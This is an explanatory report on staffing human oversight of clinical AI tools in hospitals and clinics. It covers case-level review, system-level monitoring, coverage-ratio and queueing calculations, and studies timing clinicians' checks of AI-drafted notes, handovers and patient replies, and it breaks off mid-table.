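# Matching human oversight to the scale of AI use in clinical care: staff, review time and expertise

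## Who oversees AI in clinics and hospitals, and what the work involves

Human oversight of clinical AI means finding and correcting the errors that AI systems make in patient care. Hospitals and clinics use these systems to read scans, estimate risks, write notes and answer patients' questions. Regulators generally want a person to check a system's output before it reaches the patient, and this is usually a doctor or nurse who already has patients to look after. Other staff monitor how a system performs over months and decide whether the hospital should keep using it.

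*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an endocrinologist, a specialist in glands and hormones, examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could put the patient through unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay. Most of the paperwork and legal risk in this account comes from overriding the tool, so a busy clinician who half-doubts it has some reason to go along with it.

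### The tools, and how they go wrong

Emergency departments use risk scores to estimate the chance that a patient has, or will soon have, some condition. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that these scores are often built in-house and unregulated. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives an example of how such a score could fail. A model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might treat a bed in intensive care as a sign of sepsis if it was trained mostly on intensive care cases. It might then underestimate the risk for patients on general wards, even when their symptoms are clear.

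Image-reading tools, which regulators treat as medical devices, mark suspicious areas on scans and X-rays. Their errors are missed findings and false alarms. Note-writing tools, also called ambient scribes, record a consultation and draft the clinical note. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on these tools, points to omissions and changes of emphasis, which are hard to catch because the finished note doesn't show what is missing. Other language models draft replies to patients' messages to their doctors. The typical danger with these is a hallucination, a false statement in fluent, confident prose.

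Conversational systems deal directly with patients. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* describes two recent systems, one from Doctronic that renews prescriptions autonomously in a Utah pilot, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which tailors its answers to the medical records and wearable data that users upload.

How much a tool may do by itself matters as much as what kind of tool it is. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a scale of five levels. At the first two, the system informs or advises. At the third, it prepares an action, such as an order, and a clinician must approve that action before it goes ahead. At the fourth, it acts within set limits without case-by-case approval, and at the fifth, it manages care adaptively. The scale grades each task in its workflow rather than each product, so one product can have tasks at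 two levels. Oversight changes most between the third and fourth levels. From the fourth level up, nobody has to check each action beforehand, so protection has to come from limits on the system and from people who monitor its results.

### Case-level review and system-level monitoring

In case-level review, a clinician checks one AI output about one patient, before or after anyone uses it. System-level monitoring tracks an AI system's performance across many patients over time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight, illustrates both with a tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding and other acute problems. The tool highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and moves worrying scans up the radiologist's list.

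The radiologist who reports the scan does the case-level review, checking the tool's output against the image, earlier scans, the patient's history and the tool's known weak spots, such as blurring from patient movement, changes after surgery, or calcifications. The radiologist can ignore or override the output, change the report, read the scans in a different order, ask for a second opinion, or call the stroke team or a neurosurgeon. This work is continuous, and Gaube and colleagues list time pressure, interruptions and high workload as the constraints on it. Missed bleeds are the more serious problem, because a radiologist who relies on the tool to sort the list may be falsely reassured by a scan without a flag.

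System-level monitoring falls to senior radiologists, the leads for each type of scan, safety and quality teams, and system designers. They look mostly at rates and patterns: how often the tool raises an alert, where radiologists' overrides cluster, what incidents staff report, and whether anything changed after a software update. They do this weekly or monthly, and again after an incident, partly to catch drift, a change in the system's performance as patients, practice, data or software change. They have wider powers than the radiologist and can demand retraining, confine the tool to certain groups of patients, rewrite the reporting protocol, or suspend the tool while they investigate. Gaube and colleagues add a third layer for compliance, in which regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies can restrict a system or withdraw its certification.

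A radiologist who overrides a false alarm protects that patient, but can't tell from one scan whether false alarms have doubled since the new scanner arrived. The monthly review may show the increase, but too late to help the patients whose scans it covers. The two jobs also depend on each other. Overrides and incident reports are among the monitoring team's main signals. If radiologists slip into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, they will override less often. The monitoring team could then see few overrides on its dashboard and conclude that a failing tool is working well.

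### Deployment scope and oversight capacity

How much oversight a hospital needs depends on the system's deployment scope, meaning the number of sites and patients it covers, its outputs per day and the harm an error can cause. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes that the EU's AI Act similarly requires oversight in proportion to risk and context.

Suppose a tool reads chest X-rays for pneumonia on one ward. It produces 20 outputs a day and gets 5% of them wrong, which is one error a day. If the doctors catch nine errors in ten, they miss one every ten days. They know the X-ray machine and the patients, and can stop the tool with a phone call. If twenty hospitals use the same tool at 200 outputs a day each, with the same error rate and equally good reviewers, the reviewers will miss 20 errors a day in total.

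An AI tool's error rate will probably differ between hospitals. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), an account of work by the law professor W. Nicholson Price II, describes a pneumonia algorithm that performed well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others because it had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment. Clinicians at each hospital see only that hospital's X-rays, so they have little to compare the tool's performance with. Someone has to test the tool at each hospital, compare the results, and have the authority to switch it off at one hospital or all of them.

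Oversight capacity is what an organisation has available to oversee AI: time, expertise, monitoring resources and response capacity. Time means staff hours, which must cover the number of outputs multiplied by the minutes each one needs. Expertise means knowing both the medicine and how the particular system fails, and Price argues that many clinicians lack the latter. Monitoring resources are data feeds, audit logs and dashboards, and people who can interpret them. Price adds that many smaller or poorer hospitals cannot supply these and rely on their clinicians instead.

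Response capacity is the ability to act on an alert about a patient or a fault in the system, including by stopping the system. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says that overseers must have the authority and the technical means to deactivate a system. Response capacity also depends on whether staff can handle the patients the system flags. *From model failure to system harm* gives the example of an alert threshold that finds more sick patients but makes care worse, because the extra referrals exceed what the specialists can handle and everyone waits longer.

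Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. The commentary sets out similar conditions for the reviewer, who needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A reviewer who lacks the time, information or authority to find and correct an error is reviewing in name only, but their signature looks the same in the record as one from a proper review.

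*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* uses the discharge of newborn babies to show how a professional can be responsible for information they had no chance to observe. Knowledge about the baby is spread across bedside staff, the family, several professions and the records, but when AI drafts a document, a professional is still responsible for the whole final version.

### The dispute over clinician review

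The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to Toro-Tobon and colleagues. Under the FDA guidance quoted in The Regulatory Review, products should give clinicians enough information about the patient to see why the AI made its recommendation, so that they can "apply their own judgment" to the final decision.

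There are decent reasons to have clinicians review AI output before it is used. A regulator can test whether a tool works in general, and a hospital can test whether it works on its own wards, but neither is in the room with the patient. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026), though critical, accepts that the clinician presumably knows both the patient and the local health system. Medical Protection lists the usual reasons as professional judgement, context and accountability. Review before use also lets promising tools reach patients sooner than they would if developers had to make them safe without a clinician's help.

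*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises an essay in which two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, make a separate case for human accountability. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a human must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and own the outcome, however accurate the AI becomes. Their argument does not depend on doctors being good at spotting an algorithm's errors.

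*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) criticizes the policy's expectation that clinicians will catch AI errors. It says human vigilance is unreliable, so designers should build tools that make it more effective. One problem is vigilance decrement, which AHRQ describes as people paying less attention when a system is rarely wrong and therefore missing the few errors it makes. As a result, a tool can become harder to oversee as it improves. Time pressure and high workload also make automation bias more likely.

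Toro-Tobon and colleagues go further, calling it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably detect the errors of complex AI systems. They argue that the policy shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. This partly answers Parsons and Rodman, since it is unfair to hold people responsible for outcomes they had little chance of changing. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, describe much of today's oversight as symbolic. They add that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries have so many patients that it is unrealistic to require a human to be continuously available.

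*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but lowered its actual accuracy in steps, from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then zero. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%.

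Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, but overall this did not help. These first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so some participants were abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

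These results also give some support to clinician review. In the last block the AI was always wrong, and participants overrode it with the correct answer 58% of the time. But the people who answered unaided first did better before they saw the AI's advice than after. The test was easier than clinical work in some ways, because participants had a quiet room, a single task and unlimited replays, but harder in others, because they had no vital signs and no patient to examine. In the last block, the sounds and pictures also came from different recordings, which may have confused people apart from the AI's errors. In *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, the safety researcher Ratwani told Healthcare Innovation about a study of AI replies to patients in which 75% of the physicians missed an error in the message.

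Human review of AI can do harm, according to an August 2026 JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who corrects its errors is likely to make the results worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a human lowered performance when the AI was the stronger of the two. The first block of the heart-sound experiment fits this finding, with the AI scoring 90% and participants using it 81%. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians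 both hold that AI should support physicians' judgement and leave the decisions with them.

Pooled evidence does not yet show whether combining clinicians with language models improves results. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, identifies a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues as the most direct comparison. Its estimates sometimes favoured the combination of human and AI, but they were so imprecise that another hospital using the same approach might see no benefit or worse results.

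## Calculating whether reviewers have enough time

A hospital can estimate whether its reviewers have enough time by comparing the minutes they have with the minutes the work needs. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this as a condition for any institution where people are accountable for approving AI output. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. V × L is the review load. Both L and C refer to review at the depth the institution requires, so a clinic can't meet the condition by counting a ten-second glance as a review.

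The coverage ratio is C/(VL), the available time divided by the review load. If it is one or more, reviewers have enough time, at least on average. If it is below one, they have to skip some outputs or check them less thoroughly.

Naito's L includes the time it takes to read the AI's statement, work out what kind of statement it is (a fact, say, or an inference), judge whether it is right, and act on it, for instance by revising a treatment plan. A more accurate model mainly reduces the judging time, partly because people check less when errors are rare. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) reports a test with three physicians in which the AI's drafts were about as good as a clinician's, but review took as long as before because the physicians still had to verify everything. A clinic therefore shouldn't assume that a better model will lower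 L.

Software can do some of the checking, such as comparing a dose in a draft note with the prescription record. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economics paper, gives an example in which software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% gets done. If the number of outputs doubles and the staff stays the same, only 40% gets done.

### A clinic with half the time it needs

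In a hypothetical clinic with 10 physicians, each physician receives 20 AI-drafted notes and 30 AI-drafted replies to patients every day. If a proper check takes 4.5 minutes for a note and one minute for a reply, each physician needs 90 minutes for notes and 30 for replies, or 120 minutes in total. Each has 60 minutes available for review, so the coverage ratio is 0.5.

Let p be the share of outputs that contain an error, and d the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers then catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1−d). If 2% of the clinic's 500 daily outputs contain an error, there are 10 errors a day. The table assumes that physicians catch 80% of errors when they have enough time and 40% when they don't. There is evidence that busy reviewers miss more errors, but the size of the drop from 80% to 40% is an assumption.

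| Situation | Outputs a day | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, 80% detection | 500 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Too little time, 40% detection | 500 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Too little time, twice the outputs, 40% detection | 1,000 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The clinic's managers can count only the errors that someone catches. When detection falls to 40%, they see half as many errors as before and might conclude that the tool has improved, although missed errors have tripled. If the number of outputs then doubles, they see eight errors a day, as they did when the physicians had enough time, but the physicians now miss 12 a day instead of two.

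Managers probably see even fewer than this, because a physician who corrects a wrong dose in a draft may not report it. Hospitals often fail to record even actual harm. The US health department's inspector general found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, and hospitals had failed to capture 49% of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) explains that often staff did not think of the event as harm, or standard practice did not require them to record it. These events did not involve AI, but a wrong sentence in a note is presumably easier to overlook than an injured patient.

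Errors can increase even as the error rate falls, if the number of decisions grows fast enough. An earlier paper, Naito's *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), gives the example of a drug regulator that wrongly approves 0.1% of 1,000 applications a year, which is one harmful drug. If AI raises the number of applications to 100,000 and better screening cuts the error rate to 0.01%, the regulator approves ten harmful drugs a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the example leaves out the good drugs among the extra applications. A clinic would similarly have to ask what its extra AI outputs do for patients, and how many errors its physicians made when they wrote the notes themselves.

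### Skimming everything or skipping half

The number of errors that get through also depends on how the physicians use their hour. Suppose each physician properly checks half of the notes and half of the messages, and signs the rest unread. They catch 80% of the errors in half of the outputs, which is 40% overall, the figure in the table. If they instead check all the messages first, they have 30 minutes left, enough for about seven of the 20 notes. The clinic then misses about four errors a day instead of six, assuming notes and messages are equally likely to contain an error. But all the unread outputs are now notes, and an error in a note stays in the patient's record.

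They could also skim everything in half the proper time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of AI-assisted work, assume that the first moments of a check find the most errors and that each further minute adds less. They write the chance that an output still contains an error after review as

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

where r is the review time, p₀ is the chance of an error before review, p∞ is the chance of an error that no amount of review would find, and κ is the reviewer's skill. If p∞ is zero and a full check catches 80% of errors, a check of half the length catches 55%. The clinic would miss between four and five errors a day, so skimming everything would be better than leaving a random half unread.

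Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) would expect the opposite. *The Responsibility Vacuum*, their paper on software teams that approve AI-written code, argues that review fails once the time per decision falls below some minimum. Reviewers can then no longer work out what they are approving, and rely on proxies such as whether the code passed automated tests. If the same is true in clinics, physicians who skim every output might catch almost no errors, and would do better to check half the outputs properly.

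Neither paper tests its assumption on reviewers, and each could be right about a different kind of error. A physician may spot a wrong drug name in a few seconds. But they can only notice that the note leaves out a symptom by remembering the consultation and comparing it with the text, and a quick skim probably doesn't allow that.

### Peaks and queues

A coverage ratio calculated from averages can hide days when reviewers don't have enough time. Suppose a clinic has 600 minutes of review time every weekday, and needs 720 on Monday and 420 on each of the other four days. Its ratio is 1.25 for the week but only 0.83 on Monday. Spare time on Thursday doesn't help with a message that needed an answer on Monday.

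Even without a Monday peak, outputs arrive irregularly, and this makes a ratio of one too low. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. Utilisation, usually written ρ, is the share of reviewers' available time that the work takes up, so ρ = VL/C, or one divided by the coverage ratio. For a single reviewer, if outputs arrive at random and review times vary widely, the simplest formula is

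average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average review time

With an average review time of 4.5 minutes, it gives these waits:

| Coverage ratio | Utilisation (ρ) | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 50% | 4.5 minutes |
| 1.25 | 80% | 18 minutes |
| 1.11 | 90% | 41 minutes |
| 1.05 | 95% | 86 minutes |
| 1.00 | 100% | grows without limit |

Waits grow sharply when reviewers are busy almost all the time, because a reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock can't save that time for the rush at eleven. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits than a lone reviewer, but it also needs spare time. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the condition that cases must arrive more slowly than a team of k experts can process them together. Sharing a queue is hard with AI-drafted notes because the physician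 who saw the patient is the best person to check the note.

Researchers have already applied this mathematics to health care. *A Spoonful of Math Helps the Medicine Go Down* (Foster, Hosking and Ziya, 2010) applies it to a hypothetical drug treatment facility, and *Patient coordination during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Amsterdam region* uses it to model hospital beds.

AI can make queues longer even when it saves time on average. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual tasks that take about an hour each with AI-assisted tasks that take 51 minutes on average. Most of the AI-assisted tasks need only a half-hour check, but in 15% of them an error gets past the check and takes much longer to fix later. These long repairs delay the tasks queued behind them. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without. AI shortens the wait only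 when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, which is already close to the manual team's limit.

In practice, a clinic's queue will stop growing because someone will start signing drafts unread. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when human checking is scarce, economic pressure leads organisations to use unverified output rather than slow down. Bartolucci and Vivo show how this could be a rational choice for the reviewer, even without laziness or automation bias. In their model, a reviewer looks at the warning signs in a draft and checks it only if the chance of an error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the penalty for making everything else in the queue wait, K is the penalty for a missed error, and κ is again the reviewer's skill. In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common, the queue gets longer, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer would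 sign a draft with a 25% chance of an error without checking it.

Drift causes a similar problem. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system that handles easy cases itself and sends uncertain ones to a fixed team of experts. When the system becomes less reliable, more cases need an expert, so the team is most likely to be overwhelmed when patients most depend on it. They prove that when workload and drift are too high together, no rule for choosing which cases to send can keep the work safe without the queue growing without limit. A hospital can always shorten the queue by sending fewer cases, for example by raising an alert threshold, but the AI then decides more of the uncertain cases alone.

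### When the load grows faster than the staff

A clinic that has enough time today may not have it in three years. If the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year and staff time by a fixed amount, the load eventually overtakes the staff, however much spare time they had at the start. Compound interest overtakes simple interest for the same reason. In Naito's model this happens after t years, where

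(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

Here g is the yearly growth of the load, s is the coverage ratio at the start, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of the original. Suppose a clinic starts with twice the review time it needs and its load grows by 30% a year. If it hires nobody, it will have enough review time for 2.6 years. If it adds a tenth of its original capacity every year, it will have enough for 3.9 years, about 15 months longer.

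If the review load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity always adds about 2.6 years before the load exceeds capacity, because the load doubles in that time. Permanently cutting the load by 95% would add 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more in the long run. Halving the growth rate to 15% would nearly double the time the clinic had left.

The ten-physician clinic has a coverage ratio of 0.5, so doubling each physician's review time to two hours a day would bring it to one. If the review time needed then grew by 30% a year, the ratio would fall to 0.77 after one year and return to 0.5 after 2.6 years, even with every physician still reviewing for two hours a day.

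The 30% is only an illustration, and the result holds only if the growth continues. Once every visit has an AI-drafted note and every message an AI-drafted reply, the load from those two tools can grow only as fast as visits and messages do. One round of hiring might then be enough for years. If staff time also grows by a percentage each year, the load will overtake it only if the load grows by a higher percentage.

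Naito calls V × L ≤ C an uncalibrated hypothesis. Nobody has measured C for a hospital, meaning the amount of review its staff can do before they start missing more errors. A hospital could estimate it by comparing reviewers' daily volumes with their error rates, and by planting known errors to see how many they catch. Naito's simulations of when capacity runs out also leave out queues and the drop in error detection when reviewers are overloaded. Until a hospital has its own measurements, the coverage ratio is more useful for spotting a large shortage, such as a ratio of 0.5, than for distinguishing 0.95 from 1.05.

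### Do clinics control their caseload?

Naito developed the growth argument for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like. Naito explicitly excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff. In that setting the institution controls its caseload, so hiring and training may keep up. Naito's earlier paper did not make this exception, and listed doctors among the reviewers who should have a hard daily limit on AI-assisted cases.

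The exclusion is reasonable for a lot of hospital AI. A tool that reads chest X-rays produces one output per X-ray, and having the tool doesn't give anyone a reason to order a hundred times as many. Installing it raises the review load once, so the hospital can plan for the increase.

The argument is less convincing when a hospital has several tools. V, the number of outputs to check, is then the number of patients multiplied by the outputs for each one. A physician who sees 20 patients a day and gets a draft note for each has 20 outputs to check. If the tools also produce a draft referral letter, a suggested billing code and a risk score for each patient, the physician has 80 outputs to check for the same 20 patients. In principle, the hospital can still control V by not buying more tools. But if each department buys its own, the hospital may never add up the total review time.

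Tools that patients use themselves are closer to Naito's patent office. Patients can start a chatbot conversation at any hour with little effort or expense, and if a clinician has to review each one, the number of conversations patients start determines how much review is needed. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) studied g-AMIE, a system whose consultations a physician reviews afterwards. The review took roughly 40% less time than text-based consultations had taken in earlier work. With that saving, physicians would spend as much time as they did without the AI once the number of consultations rose by about two-thirds. The 40% comes from comparing separate studies with simulated consultations, so the break-even point in a real clinic could be quite different.

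Even a department with a fixed staff may not control its caseload. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every UK radiology department answered, found that complex imaging grew by an average of 5.9% a year over five years, while the workforce that interprets it grew by 3.9%. In the latest year, imaging grew by 9% and the workforce by 4.3%. Much of the demand comes from outside the department, for example when new clinical guidelines call for extra scans. The College, which campaigns for more radiologists, doesn't blame AI for the growth. Three-quarters of departments use AI, and of those that use it to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters say it has had no effect on their workload.

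These rates are far below 30%. Suppose a department started with a coverage ratio of one, its AI outputs grew at the same rate as scans, and its review time grew at the same rate as staff. The ratio would fall to 0.9 in five to six years at the five-year average rates, or in a little over two years at the latest rates. That is slow enough for a hospital to respond by hiring if it is allowed to, but 38% of UK radiology departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share in the previous year.

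## How long it takes to check AI notes, messages and diagnoses

The coverage ratio depends on how many minutes a proper check takes, but few studies have measured this. Most have measured net time saved, which is how long a task took before the AI tool minus how long it takes now, including the checking. A hospital needs both numbers. Suppose a nurse used to spend four minutes writing a summary and now spends two minutes checking an AI draft. The net saving of two minutes helps the hospital decide whether to buy the tool, but the hospital also has to find two minutes of review time for every draft, which is its review load.

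### Notes drafted from a recorded visit

Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine primary care doctors in a mock clinic in Toronto. Each doctor saw four patients played by members of the research team, two with an AI scribe and two without, and had to finish each note before the next patient came in. Average typing time fell from 329 seconds per patient without the scribe to 99 with it, and the paper reports a 69% cut in documentation time. But this measure covers only typing, handwriting and pasting, so it leaves out any time doctors spent reading the AI's draft without editing it.

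The time from the end of the visit to the finished note is a better guide to checking time. It rose from 155 seconds without the scribe to 209 with it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Doctors without the scribe had already typed much of the note during the visit. Those with it waited about 29 seconds for the draft, then spent about three minutes reading it, correcting it and pasting it into the record. The whole encounter took 861 seconds with the scribe and 923 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The doctors always used the scribe on the second patient of each pair, so practice may have slightly improved the times with the scribe.

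*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes for dentists, gives a longer mean time of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. The example of the hypothetical ten-physician clinic uses this figure. It comes from simulated consultations, for which the review cites two 2025 studies, one by Biro and colleagues and one by Foo and colleagues. The time to a finished note varied between products, so a clinic shouldn't assume that notes from its own scribe will take 4.5 minutes to edit.

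In real clinics, researchers have mostly timed checking together with other work. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) had observers sit in the consulting rooms of nine clinicians at Singapore General Hospital and time 169 consultations, 78 of them with an AI scribe that the hospital had built. Average time at the computer was 5.3 minutes per consultation without the scribe and 4.5 minutes with it. The 4.5 minutes included waiting for the draft, reviewing and editing the note, and copying it into the record. The observers did not time these steps separately, so we know only that checking took less than 4.5 minutes on average.

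The total time per patient hardly changed in Singapore, at 13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it, but clinicians spent more of the consultation looking at the patient. All nine clinicians were experienced users of the scribe, and they chose which clinic sessions the observers watched, so a hospital that has just bought a scribe may save less time.

Larger studies rely on electronic record system logs, which record how long clinicians work in the notes but not how much of that time they spend checking. In a paediatric pilot with 84 clinicians, *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* found a mean saving of 2.8 minutes in notes per appointment. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a 2026 study in which clinicians who used a scribe for more than half of their visits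 had three times the reduction in documentation time. Only 32% of users used it that often. Practice may explain the larger reduction, but clinicians whose drafts need little correction also have more reason to keep using the tool.

### Nursing handovers in Taiwan

Nurses write a handover document for each patient so that the next shift knows the patient's condition. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on three hospitals in Taiwan that added Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to their nursing record system in October 2024. When a nurse clicks on a patient, the system collects recent vital signs, test results and other data, and the model drafts each section of the document. The nurse then reviews the draft, revises it and clicks to confirm. The system logs the time from the first click to the last.

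In September 2024, before the change, a document took 3.45 to 4.32 minutes on average, depending on the hospital and shift. From October to December it took 1.17 to 2.54 minutes. According to the paper, the model's drafting took 9 to 20 seconds of this and the nurse's review took 1.02 to 2.20 minutes.

These review times are the closest thing to a direct measurement of checking in routine care, but the hospitals may not have timed drafting and review separately. The average drafting time is 15% of the average review time for every hospital, shift and month, which would be unlikely if they had. The combined time is more reliable, and it implies that an average check took at most about two and a half minutes.

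The times also varied a lot. The shortest average review time was 1.02 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1.62 minutes. Because no review can take less than zero minutes, a few long ones probably raised the average above the typical time. Nurses revised 51% to 86% of drafts, again depending on the hospital, shift and month, and confirmed the rest unchanged.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the three hospitals together saved 474 to 981 hours a month. They multiplied the minutes saved per document by the number of inpatients, about 22,000 a month. But each inpatient needs several handovers during a stay, and the logs contain about 107,000 handover documents for October alone. Multiplying by the number of documents instead gives about 1,900 hours for October if each document saved 63 seconds, as the paper's statistical model estimates. It gives about 3,600 hours if each saved two minutes,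 the difference between the plain averages before and after.

The published estimate is therefore probably too low, if the before-and-after comparison is fair. The comparison includes only one month of data from before the change, and the hospitals redesigned the handover form at the same time. Some of the saving presumably comes from ordinary software that fetches test results, which nurses used to look up in separate systems.

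Based on the same logs and the review times in the paper, nurses spent roughly 3,000 hours checking drafts in October, which is the work of about 19 full-time equivalents at the paper's assumed 160 hours a month. This doesn't mean the hospitals needed 19 extra nurses, since writing the documents by hand had taken longer. But if the hospitals had treated all of the old writing time as free for other work, they would have left no time for checking.

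### Replies to patients' messages

A clinician can read a patient's message and answer it in a few minutes, so an AI draft has less writing to replace. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used the record system's audit logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The AI drafted a reply to every incoming message. Staff could start with the draft, begin a reply from scratch or use their usual reply window, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. They used the draft 19.4% of the time, and use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the model.

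Using an AI draft cut turnaround time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds per message according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. That implies a turnaround of about five minutes. The comparison may overstate the time saved, since staff probably chose drafts for messages that were easy to answer anyway.

The system also wrote drafts for messages that needed no reply, and these made up 80% of the total. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether anyone read these drafts. They estimated that reading both a draft and the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone.

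Reading unused drafts could quickly use up the time saved. For example, of every 100 messages, 20 get a reply. If staff start from the draft for about a fifth of those replies, they use four drafts and save 80 seconds in total. If a patient's message takes 20 seconds to read, its draft takes another 27 seconds, so reading three of the 96 unused drafts cancels the saving. A health system could avoid most of this lost time by drafting replies only to the kinds of message that staff usually answer, which is roughly what the researchers recommend.

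Two earlier trials, summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), also found no reduction in reply time. At Stanford, 162 clinicians and other staff had access to AI drafts and used about 20% of them. Their reading, writing and reply times did not change, but they reported significantly lower task load and work exhaustion. At the University of California San Diego, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages.

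The Stanford result suggests that drafts can make the work feel easier without making it quicker. Editing a decent draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch. This is a real benefit, but it's also a reason not to rely on clinicians' own estimates of time saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found that measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that their burden had fallen.

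### Reviewing an interview that the AI conducted

A doctor who checks a draft note has usually just seen the patient, but a physician who reviews the work of g-AMIE, the guardrailed version of Google's diagnostic system AMIE, has not. In the g-AMIE study, published in July 2025, the system interviewed the patient by text chat about symptoms and medical history. Its guardrails stopped it from giving the patient a diagnosis or personal medical advice. After the chat, it wrote a summary of the case with possible diagnoses and a plan for tests or treatment. A primary care physician reviewed and edited this material in an interface called the clinician cockpit and made the final decision. The physician could do this at any convenient time because the patient no longer had to be present.

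Google's researchers tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios, with actors as patients. They compared g-AMIE with a group of primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, both working under the same guardrails. A separate physician then reviewed the work in every case. Evaluators who did not know which group had done an interview rated g-AMIE's interviews and summaries more highly, and the final decisions were better too. The researchers caution that the test probably underestimates the clinicians, since they don't normally take a history without giving any advice.

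The review takes about 40% less time than a whole text consultation, so it still takes about 60% as long. If a text consultation takes 15 minutes, for example, the review would take nine, twice the 4.5 minutes for a draft note. This makes sense because the reviewer has to learn about a stranger's case before judging the diagnosis. A physician responsible for real patients might take longer, going back to the transcript more often or asking to speak to the patient.

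### Minutes per output, and why they differ

The studies don't support one standard time for checking AI output. The table lists the checking time for each kind of output next to the net change, because a short check doesn't always mean a large saving.

| Output and study | Time spent checking | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note, simulations cited by O´Kane and colleagues | 4.5 minutes of editing | Not given |
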